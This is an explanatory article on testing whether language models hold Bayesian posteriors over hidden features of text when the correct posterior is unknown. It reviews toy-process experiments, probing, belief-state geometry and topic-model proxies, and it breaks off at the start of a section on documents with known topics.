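# Testing language models for Bayesian beliefs when the correct posterior is unknown

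## What a posterior inside a language model would be, and why text offers no answer key

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Most current ones are transformers, neural networks with up to many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training tunes these weights to predict text well across very large collections of writing. Predicting well seems to require inferring things the text doesn't say. For example, whether "butter" or "reagent" is more likely to follow "add the" depends on the kind of document, which is rarely stated outright. Such hidden quantities exist at every scale. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives a small-scale example. The English suffix "-s" can mark a plural ("trees"), a possessive ("Dylan's") or the agreement of a verb ("runs"), and only context settles which.

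The standard way to reason about a hidden quantity in probability theory is to assign a probability to each of its possible values and revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Researchers have been asking for some years whether trained language models do something equivalent. In small artificial tasks, they can calculate the correct probabilities and compare the model against them. Nobody can calculate them for ordinary prose, so tests there have had to be indirect.

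### A recipe or a chemistry note

Suppose a text is either a recipe or a chemistry note, at even odds. The kind of text is a latent variable: a hidden quantity that shapes the words without appearing among them. The even odds are its prior, the probabilities of its values before any evidence. The first telling word is "heat". At any given position "heat" has probability 0.02 in a recipe and 0.01 in a chemistry note, and these two numbers are the likelihoods of the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

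P(recipe | "heat") = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 2/3

The result is the posterior. When another word arrives, the old posterior serves as the new prior. Let that word be "flask", with probability 0.001 in a recipe and 0.008 in a chemistry note:

P(recipe | "heat", "flask") = (2/3 × 0.001) / (2/3 × 0.001 + 1/3 × 0.008) = 0.2

"Heat" is twice as likely in a recipe as in a laboratory note, but "flask" is eight times as likely in a note as in a recipe, so together the two words favour the note. Taking them in the opposite order also gives 0.2, because the example treats words as independent draws once the kind of text is settled. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its words, which is not true of real prose.

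To predict the next word, the reasoner averages the word probabilities for the two kinds of text, weighting each by that kind's posterior probability. This average is called the posterior predictive.

| Text so far | P(recipe) | Posterior entropy | P(next word is "heat") | P(next word is "flask") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.0150 | 0.0045 |
| "heat" | 0.67 | 0.92 bits | 0.0167 | 0.0033 |
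| "heat", "flask" | 0.20 | 0.72 bits | 0.0120 | 0.0066 |

Posterior entropy measures how uncertain the reasoner is about the kind of text, and predictive entropy measures how uncertain the reasoner is about the next word. The two can differ. For example, a reasoner who is certain that a text is a recipe has a posterior entropy of zero, but still has some predictive entropy because the next word could be "salt" or "butter".

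Hidden quantities can also change partway through a text. The usual model is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. If the text had a one-in-ten chance of switching kind after each word, the reasoner would first have to lower 2/3 to 0.63 and then update on "flask", arriving at about 0.18. The posterior over the current state, updated at each step, is called a belief state. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) lists several studies that have since found belief states in the activations of transformers.

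### What there is to look at

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an "attention" step takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, with more weight on similar ones. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, identifies this step with kernel smoothing, a statistical technique from 1964. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result. The vector at each position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from its final state.

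A posterior inside a transformer should show up in the residual stream. Shalizi points out that applying any invertible linear transformation to the vectors leaves the attention pattern unchanged if one adjusts the attention weights to compensate. Single coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning, so researchers look for the posterior in directions and shapes instead.

Investigators most often use a linear probe, a linear map fitted to predict a chosen quantity, such as the probability of "recipe", from the residual stream. Principal components, which require no chosen quantity, are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, with PC1 the greatest. A posterior over two kinds of text is a point on a line segment, and a posterior over three is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The segment, the triangle and their higher-dimensional equivalents are called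 simplices. Barycentric coordinates are the weights, summing to one, that place a point among the corners, and here they are the posterior probabilities. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore looked for simplex shapes in a large model. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, so that the investigator can see how the output changes.

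The posterior discussed here is over hidden facts about the text, and it changes as the text goes on. It is different from a posterior over weights, which gives the probabilities of all the possible settings of a network's weights given its training data. An ordinary trained transformer has one setting, which stays fixed throughout a prompt. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) make the same distinction in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, where they disclaim any posterior over weights and discuss only latent task variables.

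### In-context learning and the Bayesian hypothesis

The question took its present form in work on in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Given a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 put its highest probability on "Polish". Nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the ability falls out of ordinary prediction. Each training document has a latent concept, such as the conventions of a short biography, where a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model has to infer the concept to continue the document coherently. Applied to a prompt, the same inference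 picks out the concept that the examples share:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the same posterior predictive as in the recipe example, except that it integrates over many concepts instead of summing over two kinds of text.

A prompt is a very odd document. Biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each transition between examples adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues modeled documents as coming from a mixture of hidden Markov models, one per concept, and used the log-likelihood ratio per example, r(θ), to compare each wrong concept θ with the right one, θ*. After n examples, the wrong concept's contribution is multiplied by exp(n·r(θ)). If r(θ) converges to a negative number for every wrong concept, all those factors shrink to zero and only the contribution of θ* remains. They proved that this happens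 when the evidence inside each example, summed over its tokens, exceeds a fixed allowance for the error at the transitions. Longer examples carry more evidence, which makes this condition easier to meet.

They built a synthetic dataset to go with the theory, called GINC, with about ten million tokens generated from five concepts. Small transformers and LSTMs (an older recurrent design) grew more accurate as prompts gained examples and as the examples got longer. Transformers lost this ability to learn from the prompt when the training data came from a single concept, when transitions between tokens were random, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

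All of that fits the hypothesis, but it is far from showing that the network contains a posterior. The theory assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly, and the experiments scored answers without examining activations. The GINC results also show that models with similar losses can differ widely in in-context accuracy. With a vocabulary of 50 symbols, a 12-layer transformer reached a validation loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 81%, while an LSTM with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 reached 96%. Accuracy in a 4-layer transformer also changed by 10 to 40 percentage points when the researchers reordered the same four examples. That alone does not refute the Bayesian account, since documents from a hidden Markov model are not exchangeable and an ideal predictor would show some sensitivity to order too. Later studies of pretrained models disagree. Falck, Wang and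 Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, while Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found broadly Bayesian updating from badly calibrated priors.

Agarwal and colleagues set out a theorem that gives a general reason to expect something Bayesian from training. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For any fixed context, the true conditional probabilities of the next token give the lowest average penalty. If a latent variable generated the data, those probabilities are the posterior predictive, so the best possible predictor of such data is Bayesian in its outputs. The theorem concerns the optimum, with unlimited data and capacity, and leaves open whether a particular network reaches it.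 Even a network that did would not need to represent the 2/3 internally. It might compute only the 0.0033 for "flask" after "heat", by some other route.

Outputs are in any case a poor guide to the posterior behind them. The example could include a third kind of text, a food-science article, in which every word has a probability exactly halfway between its values in the other two. A reasoner split evenly between recipe and chemistry note and a reasoner certain of the food-science article would both give "flask" a probability of 0.0045, and they would agree on every other next word. Their predictions would differ only after more evidence. Once "flask" had appeared, the first reasoner would raise the word's probability to 0.0072, while the second would keep it at 0.0045. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) constructs a similar case in linear regression,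 where two posteriors with quite different shapes have the same mean and so give the same point predictions. Falck and colleagues similarly observe that one-step predictions cannot identify the uncertainty about a latent variable, but that long continuations sampled from the model can, provided its predictions are coherent enough for such a variable to exist.

### No answer key

We can't settle the matter by computing the correct posterior for a few thousand real texts and comparing, because, as Agarwal and colleagues say, natural language provides no such posterior to check against. There are several separate reasons for this.

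Natural text has no labels for its latent variables, a lack that Levinson notes for properties of discourse. Without labels, an investigator cannot confirm that a structure in the activations is a belief about any of these variables. Labels would supply a variable's true value but not the correct posterior. If an annotator marks a text as a chemistry note, the correct posterior after the single word "heat" is still two to one in favour of a recipe. Checking that two thirds of the texts given a 2/3 probability of being recipes turn out to be recipes is not enough either, because a reasoner who ignores the words and always answers 1/2 passes that kind of check perfectly when recipes and chemistry notes are equally common.

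The priors and likelihoods are unknown too, and the posterior depends heavily on them. If recipes were ten times as common as chemistry notes in the training data, the same two words would give "recipe" a posterior of 0.71 instead of 0.2. The likelihoods are even harder to specify, because in real prose the probability of "flask" depends on the kind of text and on every word before it. A full set of likelihoods would amount to a separate language model for each kind of text. As Jerpelea (2026) puts it in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, if anyone could write English down as a set of Markov models, there would be no need for large language models.

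A model may categorize text differently from its investigators, so even perfect statistics about recipes and chemistry notes might be the wrong standard for judging its posterior. For example, training could have taught the model to distinguish instructions from reports, with most recipes counted as instructions and chemistry notes split between the two. A probe for "recipe" would then partly succeed, because most recipes are instructions. The investigator could not tell from the probe's score whether the model had a poor posterior over whether the text is a recipe or an excellent one over whether it is instructions.

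### How the claim can become empty

The freedom to choose the latent variable causes a deeper problem. Aswadi and colleagues note that any rule for predicting the next token fixes a probability for every whole sequence, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. If the latent variable is the entire document, its prior is the probability the model gives to each document. The likelihood of an opening is 1 for documents that begin that way and 0 for the rest, so applying Bayes' rule only means removing the documents that do not match and rescaling the probabilities of the others.

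Suppose a model gives "heat butter" a probability of 0.3, "heat flask" 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 to documents with a different first word. After "heat", the posterior is 0.75 for the butter document and 0.25 for the flask document, so the posterior predictive probability of "butter" is 0.75. The model's own probability for "butter" after "heat" is also 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The two agree by arithmetic, and would agree even for an untrained network with random weights. Every language model is Bayesian in this sense, so the label doesn't distinguish one model from another.

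The same problem has milder forms that are easier to miss. Jerpelea observes that a hidden Markov model can in theory reproduce any token-emitting process under the right conditions, so the hypothesis that some hidden Markov model underlies English excludes very little by itself. An investigator who studies the activations first and picks the latent variable afterwards also moves back towards the whole-document case. The claim has content when someone names a variable in advance, with few enough values that the network could get them wrong, or names an invariant, a property that can fail to hold. Falck and colleagues supply such an invariant for independent draws from a fixed source, where Bayesian prediction and exchangeability are equivalent.

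### Three claims and three strategies

Even with a named variable, "the model has a posterior" can mean three things of increasing strength. The weakest is that a probe can recover something about the kind of text from the residual stream. This is easy to satisfy, because the residual stream carries much of the text itself, and a probe that only detects the word "flask" will often classify the text correctly.

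A stronger claim is that the information has the form of a posterior. If so, the recovered quantity should be 2/3 after "heat" and 0.2 after "flask". The number of kitchen words minus the number of laboratory words would also correlate with the kind of text, but it would be zero after these two words.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the quantity. If an investigator steers that quantity from 0.2 back to 2/3, the probability of "flask" as the next word should fall by half, from 0.0066 to 0.0033, and the probabilities of other words should shift by the amounts the new posterior implies. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) injected beliefs about a traveller's preferences into a model that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights as an ideal Bayesian assistant would. Injections in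 the middle layers changed the recommendations to match. Injections in the upper layers did not, although probes could still read the belief there, so a quantity can be present without being used. Tsvilodub and colleagues also require the model to turn its beliefs into choices as Bayesian decision theory prescribes, which applies only when there is a decision to make.

Researchers have found three ways to test a language model when the text doesn't supply the correct posterior. They can use a proxy target, computing the posterior of a simpler statistical model of the same text and checking whether the language model's activations track it. They can test an invariant, such as the martingale property, under which a forecast should not change on average when the forecaster updates on data it generated itself. Or they can plant a latent variable in otherwise natural-looking text, as Jerpelea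 did, so that the correct posterior for that variable is known.

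## Small models trained on data whose posteriors are known

The standard of success for each of these strategies comes from experiments in which researchers generated the training data and so could calculate the correct posterior. Later researchers used the same measurements on large language models and looked for the same shapes.

### One step of the update

In the recipe example, the chance that the text had switched kind lowered the probability of "recipe" from 2/3 to 0.63 before the update on "flask". A hidden Markov model with any number of states calls for the same two operations at each step. Let b(i) be the current probability of state i, T(i,j) the probability of moving from state i to state j, and P(x|j) the probability that state j emits the symbol x. Once x has appeared, the new belief state is

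b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) T(i,j) P(x|j)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the possible moves, the last factor is the likelihood, and ∝ means the result is rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols (A, B and C), has become a standard test case. In the usual version, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with 0.075.

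An observer starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. Accounting for the possible moves leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the process treats the three states alike. After an A, the observer multiplies them by 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 and rescales, which gives 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, the observer first accounts for the possible moves, which changes the probabilities to 0.7725, 0.11375 and 0.11375. The observer then multiplies these by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 and rescales to get 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052.

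| Symbols so far | P(state A) | P(state B) | P(state C) | P(next symbol is A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.756 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |

The order B, A would swap the first two probabilities in the last row, so these sequences are not exchangeable. Each of the three symbols maps the triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Applying these maps over and over produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

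### The triangle in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this fractal inside a network. They trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences. The training data contained only the symbols, not the hidden states or their probabilities. After training, they ran every possible sequence of up to ten symbols through the network, recorded the final residual vector a at each position, and calculated the correct belief b for the same position. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c that bring Wa + c as close as possible to b.

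The projected activations reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical probability was off by 0.02 or less. The error stayed about the same when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, over 1,000 random splits. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the targets still formed the fractal, but the regression mapped every activation to the middle of the triangle. A linear map therefore can't produce the fractal from unrelated 64-dimensional vectors. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell along with the prediction loss, so the final pattern depends on learning as well as on the architecture.

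One weakness of Mess3 as a test is that the belief can be calculated from the three next-symbol probabilities. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.11375 + 0.65875 × P(state A), and the same formula holds for B and C. A network trained to predict the next symbol has to produce those probabilities anyway, so the Mess3 result can't show that the network holds anything beyond its next prediction.

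Shai and colleagues dealt with this by training a second network on a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where each triplet begins and has just seen its first bit should consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next, whatever the first bit was. The observer's belief must still depend on the first bit, because that bit helps determine the third. RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the beliefs as represented in the network closely matched distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. For distances between the correct next-symbol predictions, the R² was only 0.31.

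The RRXOR result is much better evidence of a posterior than the Mess3 fractal, though no single layer held the geometry. The researchers recovered it only after joining the vectors from all the layers end to end. The final layer needs only the information that bears on the next symbol, so an investigator who examines that layer alone could miss a posterior that exists earlier in the network. But joining the layers gives the regression at least 256 coordinates to fit at most 2,046 distinct histories, and more coordinates make an accidental fit easier. The best evidence against an accidental fit is that the fit for RRXOR, too, improved as the network learned to predict.

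A failure to find the geometry would not have been conclusive either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly but does not represent its beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require a posterior that a linear probe can read, though experiments have found that ordinary training tends to produce one.

The regression also does not show whether the network uses the recovered quantity. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for a circuit that performs the update. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which reuses their Mess3 network, notes that Shai and colleagues did not test the recovered directions causally, and recommends Mess3 for such tests because the correct output for any belief can be computed. For example, steering the belief from 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 to equal thirds should lower the probability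 of another A from 0.674 to 0.333.

The update formula works through a sequence one symbol at a time, but attention processes all the earlier positions at once, so it is unclear how a transformer could carry out the update. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 and derived what parallel processing would give instead. Each past symbol contributes the shift it would cause on its own, weakened by the moves between states that may have happened since, and attention adds up the shifts. For the sequence A, B the sum is 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14, where the correct belief is 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. The sum ranks the states correctly, but −0.14 cannot be a probability. The point lies outside the triangle, and later computation would have to bring it back. Activations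 in the middle of a network can therefore have a systematic shape that comes from belief updating but differs from the simplex.

### Several hidden variables at once

A text has a topic, a register, a speaker and many other properties. A reasoner who tracked them jointly would need a probability for every combination of their values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties. Fifty yes-or-no properties have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that for natural language the full simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold it only in compressed form.

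One way to compress beliefs about several variables is to use their independence. Suppose a text is a recipe with probability 0.2 and uses British spelling with probability 0.7, and that the two are independent. The four combinations then have probabilities 0.14, 0.06, 0.56 and 0.24. These can all be calculated from the two original numbers, so storing only those two loses no information. In general, a belief about a single variable with d values takes d − 1 dimensions, because its probabilities sum to one. Separate beliefs about several variables take the sum of these dimensions, while a joint belief takes one less than the product of all the d's.

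Storing a separate belief about each variable takes fewer numbers than storing a joint belief, but it loses information unless the variables are independent given the text. If half of all texts were British recipes and half were American chemistry notes, the separate beliefs would be 0.5 for British spelling and 0.5 for recipes. Those two numbers would not show that learning the spelling determines whether the text is a recipe or a chemistry note.

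In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer represents a joint belief over several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five small processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3 and two of a more general type, and merged the five symbols emitted at each step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the tokens marked them as composite. Each process has a three-dimensional state, so the joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while the five separate beliefs together vary in 5 × 2 = 10.

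After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the residual stream. A joint representation would have needed 135 for the same share. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. To find the directions that encoded each process, the researchers varied its symbols while holding the other four processes fixed, and took the principal components of the resulting activations. The five sets of directions needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped only slightly. The sets were nearly orthogonal in the first two components of each process, the number required for a belief over three states.

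The researchers then broke the independence by replacing each token with a random one with some probability. A genuine token carries evidence about all five processes and a random one carries none, but an observer can't tell which kind a token is, so beliefs about the processes become correlated. The transformers' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, even though this made their predictions less accurate. With heavier noise, the representations later expanded to recover the lost information, while with lighter noise they stayed close to the factored form.

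If large models also factor their beliefs, an investigator can look for one variable at a time in a subspace of a few dimensions instead of reconstructing a very large simplex. However, the experiment doesn't quite establish that the networks factored beliefs. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues state that the belief about each process corresponds one-to-one with the prediction of that process's next symbol, so the design has the same weakness as using Mess3 alone.

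### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues measured how closely the outputs of small transformers match Bayes' rule on artificial tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In the first task, each sequence has its own bijection, a table that pairs every input symbol with a different output symbol. The sequence reveals the table one pair at a time, and the network must predict the output for each input. A revealed output can't belong to any other input, so after k − 1 pairs from a table of V symbols, V − k + 1 outputs remain equally likely for a new input, and the correct predictive entropy is log₂(V − k + 1) bits. Every training sequence uses a new table, and with 20 symbols there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tables, so a network can't succeed by memorising them.

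With three outputs left, the next one has an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The whole table has an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, because there are six ways to complete it. Agarwal and colleagues report the first number as the "posterior entropy" for this task, but in the terms used so far it is a predictive entropy.

The second task uses hidden Markov models with five states, again newly drawn, and compares the network with the exact belief update. The paper is inconsistent about whether the network has to predict the next symbol or the hidden state. This matters because training on hidden states would directly reward the network for giving the correct posterior, which it would otherwise have to learn indirectly by predicting symbols.

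In the current version of the paper, a transformer with 2.67 million weights has a mean error of 0.003 bits on bijections. A similar transformer has an error of 0.000075 bits on hidden Markov sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. Its error rises smoothly to 0.029 bits on sequences of 50 symbols, which suggests that it learned a general procedure for updating. A variant trained without attention in its top two layers has an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50.

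These figures compare entropies, and two predictions can have the same entropy but disagree completely, for example when one is confident and right and the other is equally confident and wrong. For bijections, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions, which differed by less than 0.01 nats. The published hidden Markov results are based on entropy.

They also compared four architectures of matched size and added a third task, recalling which item went with a given cue. Mamba is a recurrent design that adjusts its memory based on the input.

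| Architecture | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The transformer's error on the hidden Markov task here is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported above. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the smaller figure comes from a model optimised for the task, although the two models have almost the same number of weights. Near-perfect accuracy therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture. Among the matched models, Mamba came closer to the Bayesian posterior than the transformer did. The feed-forward network's result is hard to interpret because Agarwal and colleagues describe its input in two ways. They say in one place that it receives the whole sequence, and in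 another that it failed because it handles each position separately, which would leave it no evidence to update on.

### Three geometric signatures

Agarwal and colleagues found three patterns inside the transformers. They propose looking for these patterns in large models, and then did so themselves. The patterns concern three kinds of vector in the attention step: the "query" at the current position, the "keys" that the network matches it against, and the "values" that it then averages.

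The first pattern is that keys for different symbols are nearly orthogonal in the lowest layer, as if each hypothesis had its own axis. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052 in the bijection network, against a reported 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But such random vectors should average about √(2/(192π)) = 0.058. Compared with that, the bijection keys are only slightly more orthogonal than chance, and the hidden Markov network's keys, at 0.061, are no more orthogonal than chance. Random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal anyway, so this pattern is weak evidence unless the baseline is right.

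The second pattern is that attention sharpens with depth. In the bijection network, queries in the lowest layer match many keys loosely, while queries in the top layers match mainly the keys of hypotheses that the evidence still allows. This resembles elimination because attention narrows to the surviving hypotheses; sharpening alone could have many causes. In ordinary text, nobody has a list of surviving hypotheses, so the same check isn't possible.

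The third pattern has mattered most for later work. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the bijection network's attention outputs along their principal components and coloured each point by the entropy of the correct posterior. Late in training, the points lay along a smooth curve, ordered from high to low entropy. Between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, the low-entropy end of the curve spread out and the predictions there became more accurate, while the attention pattern hardly changed.

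For inputs that haven't appeared before, the bijection task can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the curve reflects position. The correct entropy for these inputs depends only on how many pairs have gone by, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position, which transformers need to represent whether or not they do any inference. Repeated inputs break this link because their correct entropy is zero at any position.

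The hidden Markov task is a better test because entropy there rises and falls with the particular symbols, but the results are less clear. In Mamba, the most accurate of the matched models, the final-layer activations formed five clusters, one per hidden state. A linear probe explained only 40% of the variation in entropy, and PC1 accounted for 22% of the variance. In the LSTM, which failed the task, PC1 accounted for 92% of the variance but was almost unrelated to entropy. A single dominant axis therefore does not by itself show that a network represents a posterior, and a network can track beliefs well without one.

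### From toy processes to prose

Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, in that they show transformers can do Bayesian updating when the problem is well specified. The results don't establish whether a model trained on prose does so. In the toy experiments, the process generates all the training data, its latent variable is known, and the network must track that variable to reach the lowest possible loss. A model of English has to spread its capacity over an unknown number of variables, and improving its belief about any one of them may hardly change the loss.

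A model may not track a variable even when doing so would improve its predictions. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each of 16 labels stood for a pair of hidden symbols, with the pairing redrawn for every sequence. They measured the extra loss per token compared with an observer who knows the source exactly. After 1,024 tokens, a Bayesian reasoner who knows that pairs exist loses 0.038 bits, and one who ignores them loses 0.124. Two-layer transformers lost 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs, so they did no better than the reasoner who ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040. An investigator might have probed the two-layer networks for the pairing because optimal prediction requires it, but those networks showed no sign of using it.

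Training rewards Bayesian predictions only on the kind of data it contains, so a model's predictions may not be Bayesian on prompts that don't resemble that data. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) reported that transformers appear to deviate from Bayesian inference when they generalise to new tasks. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly in small-scale experiments and reported two departures from Bayesian inference.

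Transformers are less prone than a Bayesian reasoner to settle on a single explanation. Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two biased coins, which land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and the test sequence comes from a fair coin. Each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four. After 100 flips, a lead of ten heads is ordinary and gives odds of about a million to one. The Bayesian reasoner then predicts heads with probability 0.8, for an average log loss of 1.32 bits per flip, whereas an even mixture of the two coins would lose only 1 bit. Ujváry and colleagues compare the transformers' behaviour to tempered Bayesian inference, which discounts the evidence by raising the likelihoods to a power below one. With a power of 0.1, the same ten-head lead gives odds of only four to one, and the predicted probability of heads falls to 0.68.

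The second departure is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. If a prompt has probability zero under every explanation in the training mixture, the rule requires dividing by zero, so the posterior is undefined. Ujváry and colleagues found that transformers can still continue such prompts sensibly by combining what they have learned. For instance, a network trained only on strings that obey two rules might still follow the second rule when given a string that breaks the first. The researchers conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference based on the training data alone can explain this. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a companion workshop paper, proposes that the networks learn general algorithms in addition to fitting the mixture.

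Feder and Urbanke found much closer agreement with Bayes outside the training distribution. They trained transformers on 64 labels, each standing for a pair of symbols under a fixed code. The two symbols followed independent Markov chains. At test time they scrambled the labels. A Bayesian reasoner who still assumes the original code can never use the new structure, and Feder and Urbanke calculated that the extra loss should approach 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the reasoner's actual loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

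The two sets of results are compatible because the prompts depart from training in different ways. Scrambled labels are improbable under the training family but still possible, so the posterior exists. The second finding of Ujváry and colleagues concerns prompts for which it doesn't. Their first finding is harder to reconcile with the scrambled-label result, since the posterior exists in both cases. Feder and Urbanke's networks also differed more from the Bayesian reasoner early in a sequence. At 32 tokens the gap was 0.209 bits for a two-layer network and 0.062 bits for four-layer networks. With a large language model, investigators usually can't tell how far a prompt lies from the training data or in what way. A violation of Bayes' rule could then mean that the model has no posterior over the variable, or that its training never rewarded having one for such a prompt.

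## A topic model as a stand-in for the missing posterior

*Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test language models on natural text with a proxy target, the posterior of a simpler statistical model. The researchers probed OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's BERT for a latent variable, the topic of a document. Those language models are long out of date, but the problems with the method would arise with any model.

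### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The proxy came from a model usually known as LDA. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, treat a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A cooking topic gives "butter" a high probability, and a geology topic does the same for "sedimentary". LDA assumes that each document arises in three steps:

1. Draw the document's topic mixture θ, for example 70% cooking and 30% chemistry, from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over the points of a simplex.
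2. For each word, pick a topic at random in the proportions that θ gives.
3. Pick the word itself at random from that topic's probabilities.

Nobody writes this way, but a statistician can still use the model to work backward from the documents. Given a collection of documents and a chosen number of topics, software estimates each topic's word probabilities. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over θ for any document, though in practice this posterior is approximated because the exact calculation takes too much computation.

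In the recipe example, a text was entirely a recipe or entirely a chemistry note. LDA allows any mixture of the two. If every mixture is equally likely beforehand, the expected share of cooking is 0.56 after "heat" and 0.42 after "heat" and "flask". The all-or-nothing reasoner gave "recipe" a probability of 0.67 after the first word and 0.20 after both. Both reasoners apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same words, but their answers differ because they assume different things about how texts arise. A language model could therefore have a good posterior that doesn't match LDA's.

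Topic suits this kind of test because it depends little on word order. LDA ignores order, so it treats the words of a document as exchangeable. A recipe with its words shuffled would still leave little doubt that it was about food, but it would be impossible to tell what each "-s" marks. Zhang and colleagues reasoned from de Finetti's theorem, which implies that predicting an exchangeable sequence amounts to Bayesian inference about a hidden source. They accepted that prose isn't exchangeable but expected the result to hold roughly for topic.

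### What the probe learns to predict

For each document, Zhang and colleagues took vectors from the language model's final layer and passed them through a linear map. A softmax function then turned the results into positive shares that sum to one. The target was a single topic mixture sampled from LDA's posterior for the whole document. If g(k) is the share that the probe gives to topic k, its penalty is

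−Σₖ θ(k) log g(k)

On average, this penalty is lowest when g is the mean of the posterior over θ. Even the best possible probe therefore recovers only the average mixture, not the uncertainty around it. As in the food-science example, a share of 0.5 for cooking could mean that the text is certainly half cooking and half chemistry, or that it is equally likely to be all cooking or all chemistry.

The researchers also tried using the first token's vector, the last token's and the average over all tokens, and kept whichever gave the best score. With the average, the investigator combines the evidence from different positions, and the network may never do so.

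### Documents with known topics

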